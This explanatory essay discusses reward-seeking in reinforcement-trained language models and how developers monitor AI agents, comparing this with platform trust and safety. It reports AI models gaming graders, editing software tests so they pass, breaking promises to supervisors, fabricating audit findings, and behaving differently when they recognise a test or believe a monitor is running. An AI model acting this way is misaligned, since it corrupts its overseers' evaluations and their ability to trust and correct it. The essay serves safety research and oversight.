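Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000. If the developer instead divides the attempts among 1,000 kinds of task, the trick has only ten chances, but the general strategy still has 10,000.

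*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Reasoning about reward can dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start, when the tasks are varied enough. Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so they can't easily avoid this pressure.

The toy model doesn't show how much variety a real model would need. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that such motives will arise, and that reward-seeking is only one of several motives training could favour. One possible countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which the developer's instructions during training permit or request a shortcut, so a model that takes it is still doing as asked. A model with good aims can then score about as well as one that pursues reward.

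### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a grader rewards what developers want, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, and count a monitor of a released model as a kind of grader.

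Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which OpenAI's grader preferred one harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users preferred the alternative. A second copy was trained on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate.

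If *R* is the share of programs written in the first style, the result is

gap = logit *R*(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit *R*(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

where logit *R* is ln[*R*/(1 − *R*)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the experiment described only one party's preference, and it failed because models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing.

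To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the gaps showed whom each model had been trained to please. They mostly did, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or versions saved at successive stages of a training run, for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

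Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught it about the grader. In both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
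| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded results therefore changed little, while documents saying that it rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

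The method also picked out two open models that another group, Redwood Research, had rewarded for passing software tests and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the difference in favour of the grader, averaged over the three conflicts involving it, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to edit them seems to have made the models more attentive to graders in general.

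This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run. Højmark and colleagues looked for simpler explanations, such as later checkpoints learning the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change. But most of the tasks were short, and none of the checkpoints was the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo may have learned different habits, or the documents may have influenced it less. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because their own method had needed many revisions before it worked reliably.

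If an agent treated a monitor the way the late o3 checkpoint treated its grader, monitoring would improve its behaviour wherever it believed the monitor was running, roughly as speed cameras do with drivers. That would be useful, but the agent's good behaviour under the monitor would be poor evidence of what it does elsewhere, and gaps in monitoring like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms would matter more.

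The experiment also bears on a worry about publishing research on monitors, because language models learn from public text, including papers on how monitors work and where they fail. Højmark and colleagues showed that documents about a grader can change what a model does. But they used a very large amount of text, about 20 million words and word fragments on a single disagreement, with no ordinary text mixed in. A few papers in a huge training set would presumably have much less effect, although an agent with web access can also look them up.

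### Copies share the same flaws

Platforms face thousands of adversaries who know different things. Suppose 1,000 spammers attack a filter independently, and each has a 5% chance of knowing a trick that works. About 50 will succeed, and nearly always between 35 and 65. The platform can plan for that, and the first few successes give it examples to learn from.

Now suppose 1,000 agents are copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that this model has a habit that gets past the monitor. In the extreme case, either all of the copies get through (a 5% chance) or none do (95%). The average is still 50, but a developer that prepares for 50 will have prepared for too many or far too few. In practice, copies receive different instructions and make different choices, so their failures won't match perfectly.

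Adding more agents to check one another therefore helps less than it seems to, and it helps even less once each agent starts leaving safety to the others. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes.

The similarity between copies also helps the defender. A flaw in one copy probably exists in all of them, whereas catching one spammer reveals little about the next. The developer can investigate the flaw on as many copies as it likes, then switch every copy it runs to a corrected version.

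Withdrawing a model is a much stronger step than banning a user, because the model can't return under a new account. It is also far more disruptive. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access to it. A developer will therefore be reluctant to withdraw a model over weak evidence. If the developer trains the replacement with the same grader on similar tasks, the behavior that led to the withdrawal may return.

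The threat of withdrawal is unlikely to deter an AI agent the way a ban deters a spammer. The threat could work only if the agent anticipated withdrawal and acted to avoid it. Such an agent would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, so developers shouldn't be eager to create one.

### Records, repeated tests and internal activity

A developer can usually keep a complete record of what its agents do on its own systems, including every command in order, the files the agents saw and often the reasoning they wrote down. It doesn't have the friends lists and reshares that a platform can examine, but it can rerun a task with one detail changed and see whether the agent behaves differently. Højmark and colleagues did this by varying the agent's beliefs. A platform can't run the same experiment, which would require giving two identical spammers opposite beliefs about its filter.

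Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic monitor that did this during Claude Opus 4.8's training. It detected signs that the model was aware of being graded in around 5% of sampled episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which is better evidence that the pattern mattered than detecting it alone.

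Written reasoning is easier to understand but less complete. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of those cases. A model can also write about a grader and then do something unrelated.

Software can now run many of these investigations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and find behaviours that the researchers had hidden in those models' instructions. Haiku eventually scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

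The auditor that Rosu and Wang trained to investigate other models first learned to cheat. It made up alarming findings when they rewarded it for those, and it announced conclusions it hadn't established when they rewarded it for identifying the hidden behaviour. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they kept false alarms low by including models without hidden behaviour. The defender's tools can therefore adapt to their graders too, so a developer that trains an auditor has to check the auditor's own behaviour.

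Repeating a test is less useful if the model recognises it. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. Its developers would have wanted this answer, but it is little evidence of what the model would have done with real work. Højmark and colleagues taught models about graders through training documents partly to avoid this problem, but they don't know whether the method will work on future models that notice the beliefs it gives them.

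### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic has published several assessments of the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk very low for Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. It had found errors in its training, monitoring and security processes, and wrote that its standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In August 2026, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

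The monitoring in these reports has several layers. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists staff noticing odd behaviour while using the models, automatic review of completed Claude Code sessions, checks on pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), general security monitoring, and ways for outside users to report problems.

These layers do different jobs. Reviewing a finished session can't prevent damage done during it, but it can reveal a pattern that no single command shows. A check on a pull request can stop a bad change before it reaches the main project. Security monitoring can detect unusual access to a system without interpreting anything the agent wrote.

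Adding layers raises recall because an alarm from any one of them can start an investigation. If three layers each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of harmful actions will get past all three. If all three miss the same actions, 20% will still get through. Layers therefore help most when they check different evidence, as a code check and a security alarm do, and much less when each is a language model reading the same transcript.

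The layers also have to be running. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the August report disclosed a case of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. It also disclosed that much of the models' written reasoning had been exposed to grading pressure during training. This makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less trustworthy, for the same reason that cheating became hidden in the invented example.

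METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

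There are broadly three reasons to expect that an agent won't cause a catastrophe. It may be unable to, it may not be inclined to, or people may stop it in time. The first reason doesn't depend on trusting the agent or the monitor, because an agent that can't carry out a long, complicated plan without obvious mistakes is fairly safe even if its aims are bad and the monitor is mediocre. METR found the evidence for the other two reasons too weak to support the conclusion without the first.

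An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on tests that can still find the limits. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, so models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Those tests concern a different risk from the one METR reviewed, but a saturated test for any risk can't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond it.

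A monitor's record is also hard to interpret when the agents it watches have limited capabilities. Facebook learned how good its filters were because skilled people attacked them for years. A monitor that has faced only agents incapable of a serious covert plan may have a clean record even if it is bad at stopping such plans. People can test it with invented attacks, but those tests are only as good as their imitation of a more capable agent.

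### The dispute over the comparison

People who have worked in trust and safety tend to think that AI developers are repeating old mistakes. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on the author's 15 years in online safety and human rights, including a period at TikTok. It recommends that companies put social and legal experts on product teams, design safety in from the start, disclose failures, prepare for unexpected harm, and involve the people a product might hurt. Vykhrest points out that technology companies took years to set up a formal way of sharing information about terrorist material, and argues that AI developers must learn faster.

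Most of this advice applies whether the adversary is a person or an agent. A company that hides its failures will learn less from other companies' failures, whatever caused them. Involving the public is less useful for agents that work inside a laboratory, because outsiders never see what they do. Vykhrest acknowledges that AI differs in important ways, since agents can make decisions and act on them, and a developer may not control how other companies use its model. The advice is mostly about how to run a company, so it can be right even if platform filters are a poor guide to agent monitors.

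Willner argues that training a model to behave well involves the same task as moderation, because someone has to sort examples into good and bad before the model can learn from them. Reinforcement learning then copies the judgements of the people or models that did the sorting, including their mistakes. A grader that misread its instructions, as Facebook's reviewers in India misread the nudity rules, could teach a model the wrong behaviour.

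Willner was speaking in March 2024, and much of the training since then has used automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks avoid the fatigue and disagreement of human reviewers, but they can still reward the wrong thing, as happened when Redwood Research's models edited the tests. Willner's argument therefore still largely holds, and research on reward-seeking makes it more serious, because a reward-seeking model would look for its reviewers' mistakes, while a platform's classifier only copies them.

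The strongest reason for doubting the comparison is that an agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do next. Random sampling works for platforms because a harmful post is already harmful when it enters the sample. An agent may behave well in every sampled action today and cause harm later, when it has more access or believes that nobody is checking. Sampling can measure what agents are doing now, but to learn what they might do later, developers need experiments that put agents in new situations that the agents find believable.

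A separate objection is that platforms mostly try to reduce the average amount of harm, which they measure by prevalence. That makes sense for spam, where halving the number of messages roughly halves the nuisance, but less so if a single miss could be catastrophic. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, attempt something catastrophic in one out of every 10,000, and face a monitor with 99% recall. The monitor stops about 99 of the 100 attempts, which would be excellent for a spam filter, but there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

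Platforms do have some experience with severe harm. They set different thresholds for terrorism and child abuse than for insults, and Facebook treated the Christchurch video as an emergency, not as one more violation to count in its average. Most agent failures are also ordinary, like deleting the wrong branches of a project, and counting them is a sensible way to measure progress, so the objection applies to the few actions that nobody could undo.

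A developer can't learn much about the risk of catastrophes from a clean record. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After ten million clean tasks, the rate could still be three in ten million, or an average of three catastrophes a day on a service that handles ten million tasks a day. This bound also applies to future tasks only if they resemble past ones, and they don't whenever the developer releases a new model or gives the old one more access.
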